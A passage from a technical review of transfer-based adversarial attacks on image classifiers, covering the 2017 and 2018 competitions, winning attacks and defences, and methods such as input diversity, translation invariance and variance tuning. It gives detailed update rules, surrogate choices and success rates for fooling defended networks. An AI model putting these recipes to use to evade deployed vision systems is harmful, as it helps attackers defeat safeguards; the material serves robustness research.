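$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\big]$$

The square bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, $I_k$ is the $k$-th image, and $y_k$ is its correct label. A targeted attack earned a point only when the defence returned the target label. A defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly, against both targeted and non-targeted attacks.

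The organisers scored attacks and defences only against opponents that had processed every image, so that crashes would not affect the results. The published raw points imply that 105 defences and 145 attacks met this condition.

After the contest they also computed a worst-case score for each non-targeted attack, which is its success rate against the defence that resisted it best:

$$\frac{1}{N}\min_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\big]$$

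A defence's worst-case score is its accuracy against the attack that lowered it most. Worst-case and average scores can differ widely. The average counts every submission equally, so if thirty people submit a similar defence, an attack that beats it earns points thirty times.

### The results

| Track | TSAIL | Second place | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 (FGSM) |
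| Targeted attack | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 (iterative, 20 steps) |
| Defence | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.773 (ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2) |

The non-targeted result was nearly a tie. TSAIL's attack fooled defences 2,514 more times than the runner-up's, out of 525,000 attempts each. An attack could gain that much by fooling one more of the 105 defences on about half the images. The top four attacks were within 1.3 points of one another, and all were far ahead of FGSM.

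The worst-case scores give a different order.

| Non-targeted attack | Average success | Success against the most resistant defence |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |

The defence that gave TSAIL's attack so much trouble was probably TSAIL's own. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, quote an official competition result of 13.6% for the winning attack against the winning defence, which matches the worst-case score. The runner-up never did worse than 34.1% against any defence, so it must have fooled TSAIL's defence at least two and a half times as often as TSAIL's attack did. (The comparison is a little hard on the attack, since the same people had trained the defence on attacks rather like it.)

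One participant ranked the attacks with a method resembling PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and this produced yet another winner, the fourth-placed team iwiwi. The team's members worked at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, which took the result to mean that its attack was especially effective against the top defences.

The defence scores differ even more. TSAIL's defence correctly labelled 95.3% of adversarial images on average, but one attack cut its accuracy to 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, achieved by Rafael Moraes's entry, which averaged 87.2% and placed 24th.

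Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the averages that practical systems may be able to reach a reasonable level of robustness against black-box attacks. That seems too optimistic, because many of the attacks behind the averages were targeted, and the entrants found that targeted attacks rarely worked on networks outside the ensembles used to create them. An attacker with a single try wouldn't know which attack to choose, but most attackers can try again, so a defender should care more about the 11.8%.

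### What TSAIL submitted

The non-targeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps, with a decay factor of 1, on a weighted average of the logits of eight surrogate models. Four were normally trained networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet), and three came from ensemble adversarial training. The eighth was an older Inception v3 that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on one-step attacks, and it had a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

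The two published descriptions give different versions of the ResNet. The competition chapter, which team members co-wrote, lists a 101-layer network, while Dong and colleagues list a 152-layer one in their paper. The difference probably matters little, since it affects only one of the eight surrogates. When Xie and colleagues re-ran the attack with the 152-layer network, their rates were within about three points of the official ones on each of six defences.

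The targeted entry differed more from the method in the paper. According to the chapter, the team used this update:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y^\star)}{\mathrm{std}(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y^\star))}$$

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Clip}_{[-2,2]}(\mathrm{round}(g_{t+1}))$$

Here $y^\star$ is the chosen label. The attacker divides each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, rounds the running total to whole numbers, and limits them to between −2 and 2. The team wanted a larger choice of moves: each colour value can stay where it is or move one or two steps, whereas the sign function in the paper's version moves almost every value by exactly one step. As printed, the formula limits only the brightness range, so a value that kept taking double steps could exceed the perturbation budget, but the organisers' system pulled such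 values back to the limit before passing the image to any defence.

The surrogates for the targeted entry depended on the budget:

- For budgets below 8, the team attacked two networks for 40 steps. Inception v3 had a third of the weight and the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 had two thirds.
- For larger budgets it took 20 steps on five networks. Those same two had 4/11 of the weight each, and the three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 shared the rest.

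The Tsinghua team used only a few models for its targeted attacks. It had seen no transfer to unseen networks, so it tried instead to fool the public networks that defenders were likely to use.

### The strongest defences

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning defence, a network that cleans an image before it reaches a classifier. The first version was trained to reproduce the clean image's pixels. It removed much of the noise, but under attacks made on the classifier with a budget of 16, accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without any defence. The small errors that remained grew as they passed through the classifier's layers, until the top layers were nearly as disturbed as they were without the denoiser.

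So they instead trained the denoiser to make the classifier's high-level response to the denoised image match its response to the original, even if the pixels differed. Accuracy under the same attacks rose to 67.4%, compared with 58.0% for an Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (76.1% against 76.7%). The denoised images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones, which suggests that the denoiser works partly by adding changes that push the classifier back to the right label.

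Liao and colleagues' contest entry put a denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits. They trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on several networks at once.

The runner-up, team iyswim, took a much simpler approach, changing only the input images to the public ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. It enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels, placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros, and sometimes flipped it. It then averaged the network's predictions over 30 such versions. The same network scored 0.773 as the organisers' baseline and 0.924 with this treatment, without further training.

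Another entry, by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, came fourth. It ran a median filter over the image, replacing each value with the median of a 2-by-2 patch, and passed the result to an ensemble of adversarially trained networks. In his tests, images made on four public defended networks fooled one of the four, Inception ResNet v2, 94.4% of the time. Putting the filter in front of that network cut the rate to 30.6%. The filter barely helped an ordinary Inception v4 that the attack had not used.

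These defences all worked against attackers who didn't know about them. Sharma and colleagues point out that researchers later broke both the denoiser and the random resizing in white-box tests. (The iyswim team had reported that attackers who knew about its randomisation still couldn't break it completely.)

### How unseen the targets were

The rules described a black-box contest without queries, but attackers could predict many of the models they would face. TSAIL's attack ensemble included the public Inception ResNet v2 that most of the top defences relied on. Two of the four classifiers in TSAIL's own defence were also surrogates in its attack. Defenders had little alternative to public models, because adversarial training on ImageNet took more computation than most entrants had available. Sharma and colleagues write that the winning team chose its surrogates mainly by how likely defences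 were to use them.

The re-run by Xie and colleagues separates these cases. They rebuilt the top three defences and three official baselines, drew new random perturbation budgets as the competition had, and ran the winning attack with and without momentum to compare it with a new attack of their own.

| Defence | Relation to the attack's surrogates | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (denoiser) | two of its four networks are surrogates | 14.0% | 14.9% |
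| iyswim (random resizing) | its network is a surrogate | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Anil Thomas (several image transformations) | not given | 30.9% | 46.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained in one step | surrogate | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | surrogate | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| Inception v3 | surrogate | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Average | | 62.4% | 66.4% |

MI-FGSM succeeded 97% of the time on the three baselines, which were white-box targets, and 36% of the time on the top three defences, so the average of 66.4% does not reflect its success rate against any of them. The contest's overall figure of 78.2% must also mix white-box and transfer results, in proportions that depended on which networks people submitted.

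Attack success against the ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 depended heavily on what the attacker knew. The Tsinghua paper's 23.3% success rate was measured with this network held out of the surrogates and a budget of 16 throughout. With the network among the surrogates and smaller budgets on average, the rate was 95.4%. When the attacker had the weights but didn't know about the random resizing, the rate was 45.7%, so a shift of a few pixels removed about half of the successes.

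The re-run is also the closest thing to a test of momentum under competition conditions. Momentum added about nine points on average against the top three defences and slightly lowered the success rates on the surrogates. It added less than one point against the denoiser. Since TSAIL won by half a point, momentum may have decided the contest. But the other strong attacks came within a point or so of the winner, and the runner-up didn't use momentum. Most of these entries' lead over the FGSM baseline must therefore have come from what they had in common, and Sharma and colleagues note that most participants used iterative attacks on several networks.

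Xie and several co-authors had built the iyswim defence, so they weren't neutral about the targets in the re-run, although their results don't make that defence look good. The re-run also covered only six defences, three of them from the top of the table, and these can't represent all 105.

### The runner-up's attack

Sangxia Huang, of Sony Mobile Communications in Sweden, came second in both attack tracks. Like most entrants, he ran an iterative attack on an ensemble of networks, seven in his case. His main addition was to average the gradients, at each step, over several copies of the image with small random distortions such as rotation and stretching. An image that still fools the networks after these distortions should depend less on exact pixel positions, which the random-resizing defence disturbed. The attack also stopped using undefended networks in its later steps, since it had usually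 fooled them after three or four.

In tests on ImageNet images with a budget of 16, Huang's attack fooled a held-out Inception v4 91.7% of the time. It fooled the two ensemble adversarially trained versions of Inception v3, also held out, 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. Dong and colleagues' rates were 25 and 18 percentage points lower when they held out the same two networks in turn. The comparison isn't exact, because the surrogates differed and Huang required only that Inception v3 label the clean image correctly, so his figures include some ordinary mistakes by the other networks. Still, the gaps are large and consistent with his attack's much better worst-case score.

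The distortions severely cut the success rate of his targeted attack, even on networks whose weights he had, so he left them out. On those networks, the altered images tended to produce a wrong label other than the chosen one. He concluded that his targeted attack did not transfer well.

FatFingers, the third-placed targeted team, also found that targeted images made on single networks rarely produced the chosen label on any other network, though they did lower accuracy. Every targeted attack in the contest had a worst-case score of zero. TSAIL's score of 0.402 therefore mostly reflects how many defenders had used a familiar public network without changing its input much, and is hardly evidence that different networks share a weakness towards particular wrong labels.

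### The published code in the next contest

The rules required entrants to publish their code, and the next year's contest, CAAD 2018, showed how the methods performed once everyone had them. Its rules were nearly the same, except that the budget was fixed at 32 instead of chosen at random up to 16, and entries had 1,000 seconds to process 1,000 images on a faster graphics card. Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks and came third in defence.

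They first submitted TSAIL's non-targeted attack to a development round, cut from ten steps to seven to meet the time limit, and it came seventh. They then switched to the approach of Preferred Networks, which had trained a neural network to produce adversarial images directly. The training had taken 128 graphics processors, but it happens before the contest, and making each image takes little time. The attack network smooths away fine texture such as fur and adds patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers then label the image "jigsaw puzzle" whatever it shows, although the attack network was not trained to aim for that label.

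Sharma and colleagues compared attacks on the 1,000 practice images from 2017, with a budget of 32. They generated adversarial images at a budget of 16 and then doubled the change. In the table, NASNet is an ordinary ImageNet classifier designed by an automated search, and it was not among the surrogates.

| Target | Momentum attack, 7 steps, non-targeted | Trained attack network, non-targeted | Momentum attack, 1,000 steps, targeted | Smoothed gradients and random resizing, 10 steps, targeted |
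|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 98.5% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 72.7% |
| NASNet | 92.9% | 100% | 0.5% | 45.9% |
| TSAIL's denoiser | 69.9% | 100% | 0% | 62.0% |
| iyswim's random resizing | 71.5% | 99.9% | 0.8% | 58.4% |

The NASNet row is better evidence of non-targeted transfer than most of the 2017 scores. The momentum attack fooled that network on 92.9% of the images without access to it, although a budget of 32 allows a large and fairly visible change. At this budget, the denoiser and the random resizing, which had beaten nearly every attack in 2017, failed almost completely against the trained attack network.

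In the targeted columns, TSAIL's method transferred poorly even with far more time than the contest allowed. After 1,000 steps it almost always produced the chosen label on Inception ResNet v2 alone, but did so less than 1% of the time when the network's input was randomly resized. Sharma and colleagues then blurred each gradient with a Gaussian filter, which averages neighbouring pixels, and resized the image at random as the iyswim defence does. With ten steps, this produced the chosen label on NASNet 45.9% of the time. The zeros in 2017 were therefore at least partly due to the attacks used, and targeted transfer between ImageNet networks was possible. Sharma and colleagues called the effect of the blurring surprising and had no good explanation for it.

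Sharma and colleagues' defence shows how much an entrant could gain by predicting the attacks it would face. It kept only the two most significant bits of each colour value, added some random noise and passed the result to five public adversarially trained networks. Against their own attack network, it was right 23.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 42.0% when they made the defence return its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle". They acknowledge that they could improve it this way only because they knew exactly which attack they were submitting.

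## Averaging gradients over altered images: input diversity, translation invariance and variance tuning

Huang's runner-up attack in the 2017 contest had already averaged gradients over distorted copies of the image, and Sharma and colleagues' 2018 contest entry had blurred each gradient and resized the image at random. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups developed similar techniques into separate attacks. These attacks keep MI-FGSM's running total and sign step, and change only the gradient that enters the total. They replace the surrogate's gradient at the current image with one computed from altered copies of that image.

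### One update rule

Let $T_1, \dots, T_N$ be ways of altering an image, such as shifting it or adding noise, and let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be weights. Each step of the attack is then

$$\bar g_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \nabla_x J\big(T_i(x_t^{adv}), y\big)$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\bar g_t}{\|\bar g_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The attacker takes every gradient with respect to the unaltered image $x_t^{adv}$. If a copy is shifted five pixels to the right, its gradient is shifted five pixels back to the left so that it lines up with the original. With a single unaltered copy, the rule is MI-FGSM.

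| Attack | Where it came from | Copies used at each step | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Tsinghua | the image itself | 1 |
| Input diversity | Johns Hopkins, Oxford and two companies | one copy, randomly resized and padded with probability $p$ | 1 |
| Translation invariance | Tsinghua | copies shifted by a few pixels | 1, by an approximation |
| Nesterov | Huazhong, Peking and Cornell | one copy moved ahead along the running total | 1 |
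| Scale invariance | Huazhong, Peking and Cornell | five copies with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 | 5 |
| Variance tuning | Huazhong | the image itself, plus 20 noisy copies from the step before | 21 |

These methods alter the image to reduce the overfitting that the momentum paper had described. A surrogate's gradient at one exact image reflects some weaknesses that other networks share and some that are peculiar to the surrogate. The hope is that small alterations disturb the second kind more, so that the effects of those weaknesses partly cancel in the average. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) contains the simplest version of the idea. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to several copies of the image, averages the copies' gradients and uses the average in I-FGSM. If the image still fools the surrogate after random noise, it may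 also fool another network. The attacker is looking for a flat maximum, a high-loss point whose surroundings also have high loss, though theorists disagree about how much flatness explains transfer.

### Input diversity

In Xie and colleagues' method, at each step, with probability $p$, the attacker enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels, places it at a random position in a 330-pixel frame of zeros, and computes the gradient on the result. Otherwise the attacker uses the image as it is. With $p = 0$, the method is the same as MI-FGSM.

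They expected this to work for two reasons. First, training a network on resized and cropped versions of its images keeps it from memorising them. Second, simple transformations often make adversarial images harmless, so transformed copies are hard cases that are useful to optimise against. The team also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing with padding transferred best.

For the main tests they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their networks labelled correctly. The budget was 15, the attacks took about 19 steps of one brightness level each, and $p$ was 0.5. The first four rows of the table are for attacks on a single surrogate, Inception v3. The last three are for attacks on six of the seven networks at once, with the seventh held out as the target.

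| Surrogates | Target | I-FGSM | Diversity alone | Momentum alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 14.8% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 63.9% |
| Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 | 11.6% | 27.8% | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | 8.9% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Other six | Inception v4 | 36.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 80.6% |
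| Other six | Inception v3, adversarially trained with two frozen networks | 12.9% | 36.3% | 22.8% | 44.6% |
| Other six | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 8.8% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 39.4% |

Against ordinary networks, input diversity alone did about as well as momentum alone or slightly worse, and combining the two did far better than either. Against the defended networks, attacks using a single surrogate still rarely succeeded. With six surrogates, diversity helped more than momentum did.

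The margins over MI-FGSM may somewhat overstate the improvement. MI-FGSM's success rate against the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 was 15.8% here, compared with 23.3% in the momentum paper's similar test, though the images and settings differed. The combined attack's 39.4% is well above both.

Xie and colleagues varied the settings on the ensemble attacks. As $p$ increased, success rose on held-out networks and fell on the surrogates, though a small $p$ already improved transfer a lot with little loss on the surrogates. They suggested $p = 1$ for an attacker who expects a completely unfamiliar network. Increasing the number of steps from 15 to 31 also kept raising transfer for the version without momentum. Extra steps had the opposite effect on plain I-FGSM, and this contrast is the best evidence in the paper that random resizing reduces overfitting.

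Random resizing can also improve transfer in attacks that don't use the sign step. Xie and colleagues added it to the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses a general-purpose optimiser to find small changes. This raised the rate at which images made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 from 5.7% to 16.8%.

### From the team's own defence to its attack

Xie and colleagues took the transformation from their own defence, described in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). The defence's strength was supposed to come from the number of possible outcomes. An image enlarged to 310 pixels, for example, fits into a 331-pixel frame in 22 × 22 = 484 positions, and the size is also random.

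The defence's designers had tested attacks optimised against a small, fixed set of these outcomes. The strongest cut Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had labelled correctly when clean. They dismissed a stronger attack over many more outcomes as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that the fixed-set attack had overfitted to those outcomes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in that paper by optimising over the whole distribution of resizings, a technique called expectation over transformation.

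Input diversity is closely related to expectation over transformation, but Xie and colleagues designed it to attack unseen models. They point out that their attack doesn't average over several copies within a step, which is the core of the earlier technique. With momentum it comes close to doing so, because the running total combines gradients from many steps, about half of which use a new random resizing.

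The attack did best against the random-resizing defence, as one would expect, because it uses the same transformation. In the team's re-run of the 2017 contest, adding input diversity to MI-FGSM raised its success rate against that defence from 45.7% to 69.8%, but only from 14.9% to 20.0% against TSAIL's denoiser.

### Translation invariance

Four members of the Tsinghua momentum team next studied attacks on defended models. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) argued that defences resist transferred images because defended networks rely on different parts of a picture than ordinary networks do. They used class activation mapping, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a network's label. The maps of three ordinary networks resembled each other, while those of four defences looked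 different. They attributed the difference to the defences' training data or to the way the defences alter their input. An attack computed at one image depends heavily on the regions the surrogate uses, so on this account it mostly misses those a defended network uses.

The paper supports this explanation with a figure of example heat maps. It doesn't measure how much the regions differ across many images, or whether defences whose regions differ more are harder to fool.

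The remedy was to make the attack less tied to exact positions, by optimising one image so that it works when shifted:

$$\underset{x^{adv}}{\mathrm{argmax}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\big), \qquad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels along one dimension and $j$ along the other, with $i$ and $j$ between $-k$ and $k$. This needs $(2k+1)^2$ gradients at every step, which is 225 for shifts of up to seven pixels.

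To avoid that cost, the team replaced the sum with a single convolution. By the chain rule, the gradient of one term is the surrogate's gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same shift. They then assumed that the surrogate's gradient is almost the same at the shifted image as at the unshifted one. Under this assumption the attacker needs only one gradient, and adds up copies of it shifted by different amounts:

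$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\big) = W * \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)$$

The star stands for convolution, and $W$ is a grid of the weights, called the kernel. Each entry of the new gradient is a weighted average of the old entries around it, which blurs the gradient.

### A 3 × 3 example

Suppose the attacker allows shifts of at most one pixel, which makes nine copies. One of the paper's weighting schemes, the linear kernel, gives the unshifted copy a weight of 4/16, the four copies shifted along one dimension 2/16 each, and the four diagonal copies 1/16 each. Suppose also that the gradient for one colour channel is zero except in a 3 × 3 patch. Convolving the patch with the kernel gives

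$$\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix} * \begin{pmatrix}3&1&2\\4&-5&2\\1&3&2\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.06&0.63&0.56\\1.13&0.50&0.63\\0.81&0.88&0.81\end{pmatrix}$$

For the middle entry, the calculation is $4 \times (-5) + 2 \times (1+4+2+3) + (3+2+1+2) = 8$, and $8/16 = 0.5$. With the raw gradient, FGSM would lower the middle pixel and raise its eight neighbours, but with the blurred gradient it raises all nine. Larger kernels have the same effect over wider areas, so the changes to the image look much smoother.

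The example also shows a gap in the derivation. If the surrogate were exactly translation-invariant, so that every image and its shifted copies had the same loss, the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting the nine gradients back would then give nine identical copies, and their average would leave the middle entry at −5. The blur appears only because the paper assumes that the gradient stays put while the image moves, which is a different property. Dong and colleagues found that the loss of 1,000 images changed smoothly under shifts of up to 10 pixels, but that is little evidence about the gradients. The convolution is therefore easier to defend as a way of smoothing the gradient than as a shortcut for averaging over shifted copies.

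### Results against the defences

The 2019 paper tested its attack on the 1,000 practice images from the 2017 contest, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. The team tried three kernels and settled on a Gaussian one. The uniform kernel, which gives every shift equal weight, did worst. Success against the defences rose with kernel size until about 15 by 15 and then levelled off, so they used that size. They based this choice on tests against some of the same defences that appear in their reported results.

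The strongest attacks used four ordinary surrogates: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The eight targets were the three networks with ensemble adversarial training, the top three defences from the 2017 contest, and two defences that clean the image by JPEG compression or by smoothing it. The table gives the average success rate over all eight.

| Attack | Plain gradient | Blurred gradient |
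|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 45.6% | 72.8% |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 61.9% | 82.0% |

In the strongest attack, blurring raised the success rate from 57.7% to 82.6% against TSAIL's denoiser, but only from 82.5% to 83.4% against JPEG compression.

Chen and colleagues had found that much of momentum's advantage came from making larger changes to the image. Larger changes can't explain the first row of this table, because FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 16 whether or not the attacker blurs the gradient. The blur must have pointed the change in a direction that the defences handled worse. Results were more mixed in the paper's additional tests with an L2 budget, where blurring raised MI-FGSM's average from 36.5% to 54.0% but FGSM's only from 20.9% to 21.8%.

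Against undefended networks the team used a smaller kernel, 7 by 7, arguing that such networks already attend to similar regions. The gains were mostly modest. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, blurring raised MI-FGSM's success on Inception v4 from 47.1% to 52.4% and on ResNet-152 from 38.7% to 41.1%. VGG-16 gained more, from 50.3% to 63.4%. When the attack already used input diversity, blurring sometimes lowered success. For images made on ResNet-152, success on Inception v4 fell from 77.8% to 73.9%. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has a defence therefore has to guess which kernel to use. A later benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), also found that blurring helped against most of the defences tested and had little effect or did harm on most undefended networks.

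The different-regions argument fits this pattern, but the pattern could also arise because several of the defences smooth, resize or denoise the image, and a smooth change should survive that better than fine noise does. The small gain against JPEG compression is some evidence against this simpler explanation, since JPEG also discards fine detail. The paper's experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

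### Looking ahead, and copies at other scales

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) added two more variants in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. They applied the momentum paper's comparison between attacking and training by looking for a better optimiser and for more surrogate models, which correspond to more training data. Three of the five authors were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and the others were at Peking University and Cornell.

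They used Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a 1983 refinement of momentum, as the optimiser. The attacker first moves ahead along the running total, to $x_t^{adv} + \alpha\mu g_t$, and computes the gradient there. If the total is about to carry the image too far, this gradient can correct it one step earlier.

The published formula makes the Nesterov jump too small to change the gradient much. After division by the L1 norm, the absolute values of each contribution add up to 1 over all 268,203 colour values, so the jump averages less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level. The results do differ from MI-FGSM's, so the program that produced them probably divided by the average absolute value instead of the sum. That would make the jump large enough to have an effect, without changing MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the total.

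Lin and colleagues wanted their extra surrogates to cost nothing to train. If some alteration $T$ leaves a network's loss roughly unchanged, they treat $f(T(x))$ as a new model derived from $f(x)$, and they call this model augmentation. They multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and found that the losses of four networks stayed nearly flat between 0.1 and 1.3. The scale-invariant attack accordingly averages the gradients over five copies, with values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. (The last copy has a factor of 0.0625, which is outside the range they tested.)

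The objection to the translation argument also applies here. If the loss of every image were exactly the same at every scale, the five gradients would be identical and averaging them would gain nothing. The attack benefits because the invariance is only approximate, so the copies can have similar losses but different gradients.

In the original tests, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the Nesterov attack fooled Inception v4 on 52.6% of images. With the scaled copies added, it fooled 76.0%. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 the rates were 6.4% and 17.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the scaled copies. (The paper gives 16 steps of size 1.6, which doesn't agree with its own rule that the step size is the budget divided by the number of steps.)

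Lin and colleagues then combined these techniques in one attack. At each step the attacker jumps ahead, makes the five scaled copies, resizes and pads each at random, averages the gradients, blurs the average and adds it to the running total. With four ordinary surrogates, this fooled the three adversarially trained networks 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.6% without the Nesterov jump and the scaled copies. Against six other defences it averaged 90.3%, compared with 38.9% for MI-FGSM.

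### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, came from the same Huazhong group. They noticed that momentum methods only use gradients from points the attack has actually visited. They proposed collecting gradients from around those points too. For an image $x$, they define

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

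where each $r_i$ is uniform random noise of up to $\beta\epsilon$ per colour value. They call $V$ the gradient variance, although it isn't a variance in the statistical sense. It is a vector, the average gradient of the neighbours minus the gradient at the point itself. The attacker then corrects each gradient with the $V$ from one step earlier:

$$\bar g_t = \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y) + V(x_{t-1}^{adv})$$

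The correction is zero on the first step because there is no earlier point. Suppose that at the previous step the gradient for some pixel was −0.2 and the average over the neighbours was 0.3, so the correction is 0.5. If the current gradient for that pixel is −0.1, the attacker adds 0.4 to the running total (before the division by the L1 norm). The positive average was a sign that the negative gradient was a local quirk, and the correction carries that information into the current step.

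Variance tuning differs from plain averaging only in its one-step delay. If the attacker used $V$ at the current image, the two gradients at that image would cancel and leave the average over the noisy copies, which is the 2018 noise-averaging method with a different kind of noise. Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives the formula without the delay. Wang and He motivate their version by comparing it to variance-reduction methods in training, which steady the noisy gradients from using a few training examples at a time. The comparison is loose, since an attacker with a single surrogate has no such sampling noise.

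They used 20 neighbours and $\beta = 1.5$. With a budget of 16, the noise can be as large as 24 brightness levels, so most of the neighbours are further from the clean image than the budget allows. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives MI-FGSM, and raising it to just 0.2 helped a lot. Success on ordinary networks peaked at 1.5, while success on adversarially trained ones was still rising at that value. Using more than 20 neighbours added little.

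The table gives their results for attacks on Inception v3 alone, with 1,000 images and ten steps.

| Target | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, variance-tuned | Nesterov | Nesterov, variance-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 43.6% | 71.7% | 51.7% | 76.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 42.4% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 35.7% | 60.2% | 41.3% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with two frozen networks | 13.1% | 32.8% | 13.5% | 35.0% |
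| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 6.2% | 17.5% | 6.0% | 18.8% |

These large gains held for all four surrogates that Wang and He tried. The table also shows that the Nesterov jump alone did little against defended networks.

Variance tuning computes 21 gradients per step, one for the current image and 20 for its neighbours, so ten steps take 210 gradients, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. The last 20 go to a correction that the attack never uses. A variance-tuned version of TSAIL's 2017 entry would have needed more than two hours per batch, far beyond the contest's time limit.

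Comparisons at ten steps each don't show this difference in computation. Still, giving MI-FGSM the same computation wouldn't close the gap, because Zhang and colleagues found that tuning its settings gained it only about a point. A fairer comparison would be with plain averaging over the same 20 neighbours. Wang and He didn't include that baseline, so their results don't show whether the delayed correction is better than an ordinary average.

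### What the four-surrogate tests add

Wang and He also ran MI-FGSM on four ordinary surrogates together, which helps show how much the defended surrogates had contributed in the momentum paper, a question that paper left open. Their attack fooled the three adversarially trained networks on 39.4%, 35.3% and 24.2% of images. The momentum paper, whose surrogates included defended relatives of the target, reported 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3%. The two experiments used different images and numbers of steps, but the rates are close enough to suggest that the defended surrogates contributed little. Wang and He's surrogates still included ordinary versions of both architectures that the defended networks used.

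With variance tuning, the same test gave 67.6%, 62.9% and 50.7%. Wang and He then added input diversity, blurring and scaled copies, and the rates for the Nesterov version rose to between 92.3% and 95.5%. Variance tuning contributed much less in this combination, adding about 3 to 9 points.

Their headline result is an average success rate of 90.1% against nine further defences, for the full combination on four surrogates. Its lowest rate was 77.4%, against randomised smoothing, which labels an image by a vote over many noisy copies. In the paper's results, the best attack without variance tuning averaged 85.1%, so the improvement is 5 points. The abstract wrongly gives 85.1% as the improvement over the previous best attack.

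Five of the nine defences were image-cleaning steps that Wang and He put in front of the same network, the Inception v3 that had trained with two frozen networks. Without any cleaning, the attack fooled that network on 95.5% of images. The rate rose slightly with JPEG compression, to 97.1%, and with ComDefend, a compression network, to 97.4%. Reducing the number of brightness levels lowered it to 82.3%, and a trained purifying network lowered it to 84.0%. Much of the 90.1% therefore reflects how well the attack transfers to a single Inception network from an ensemble that included an undefended network of the same design.

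## How transfer became a lasting theme of the Tsinghua group

The translation-invariant attack came from Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang, Hang Su and Jun Zhu, four of the seven people who wrote the momentum paper. They worked on transfer both before and after it. Their papers, author lists and contest entries show fairly clearly who kept the subject going, but much less clearly why.

### Two papers from the summer of 2017

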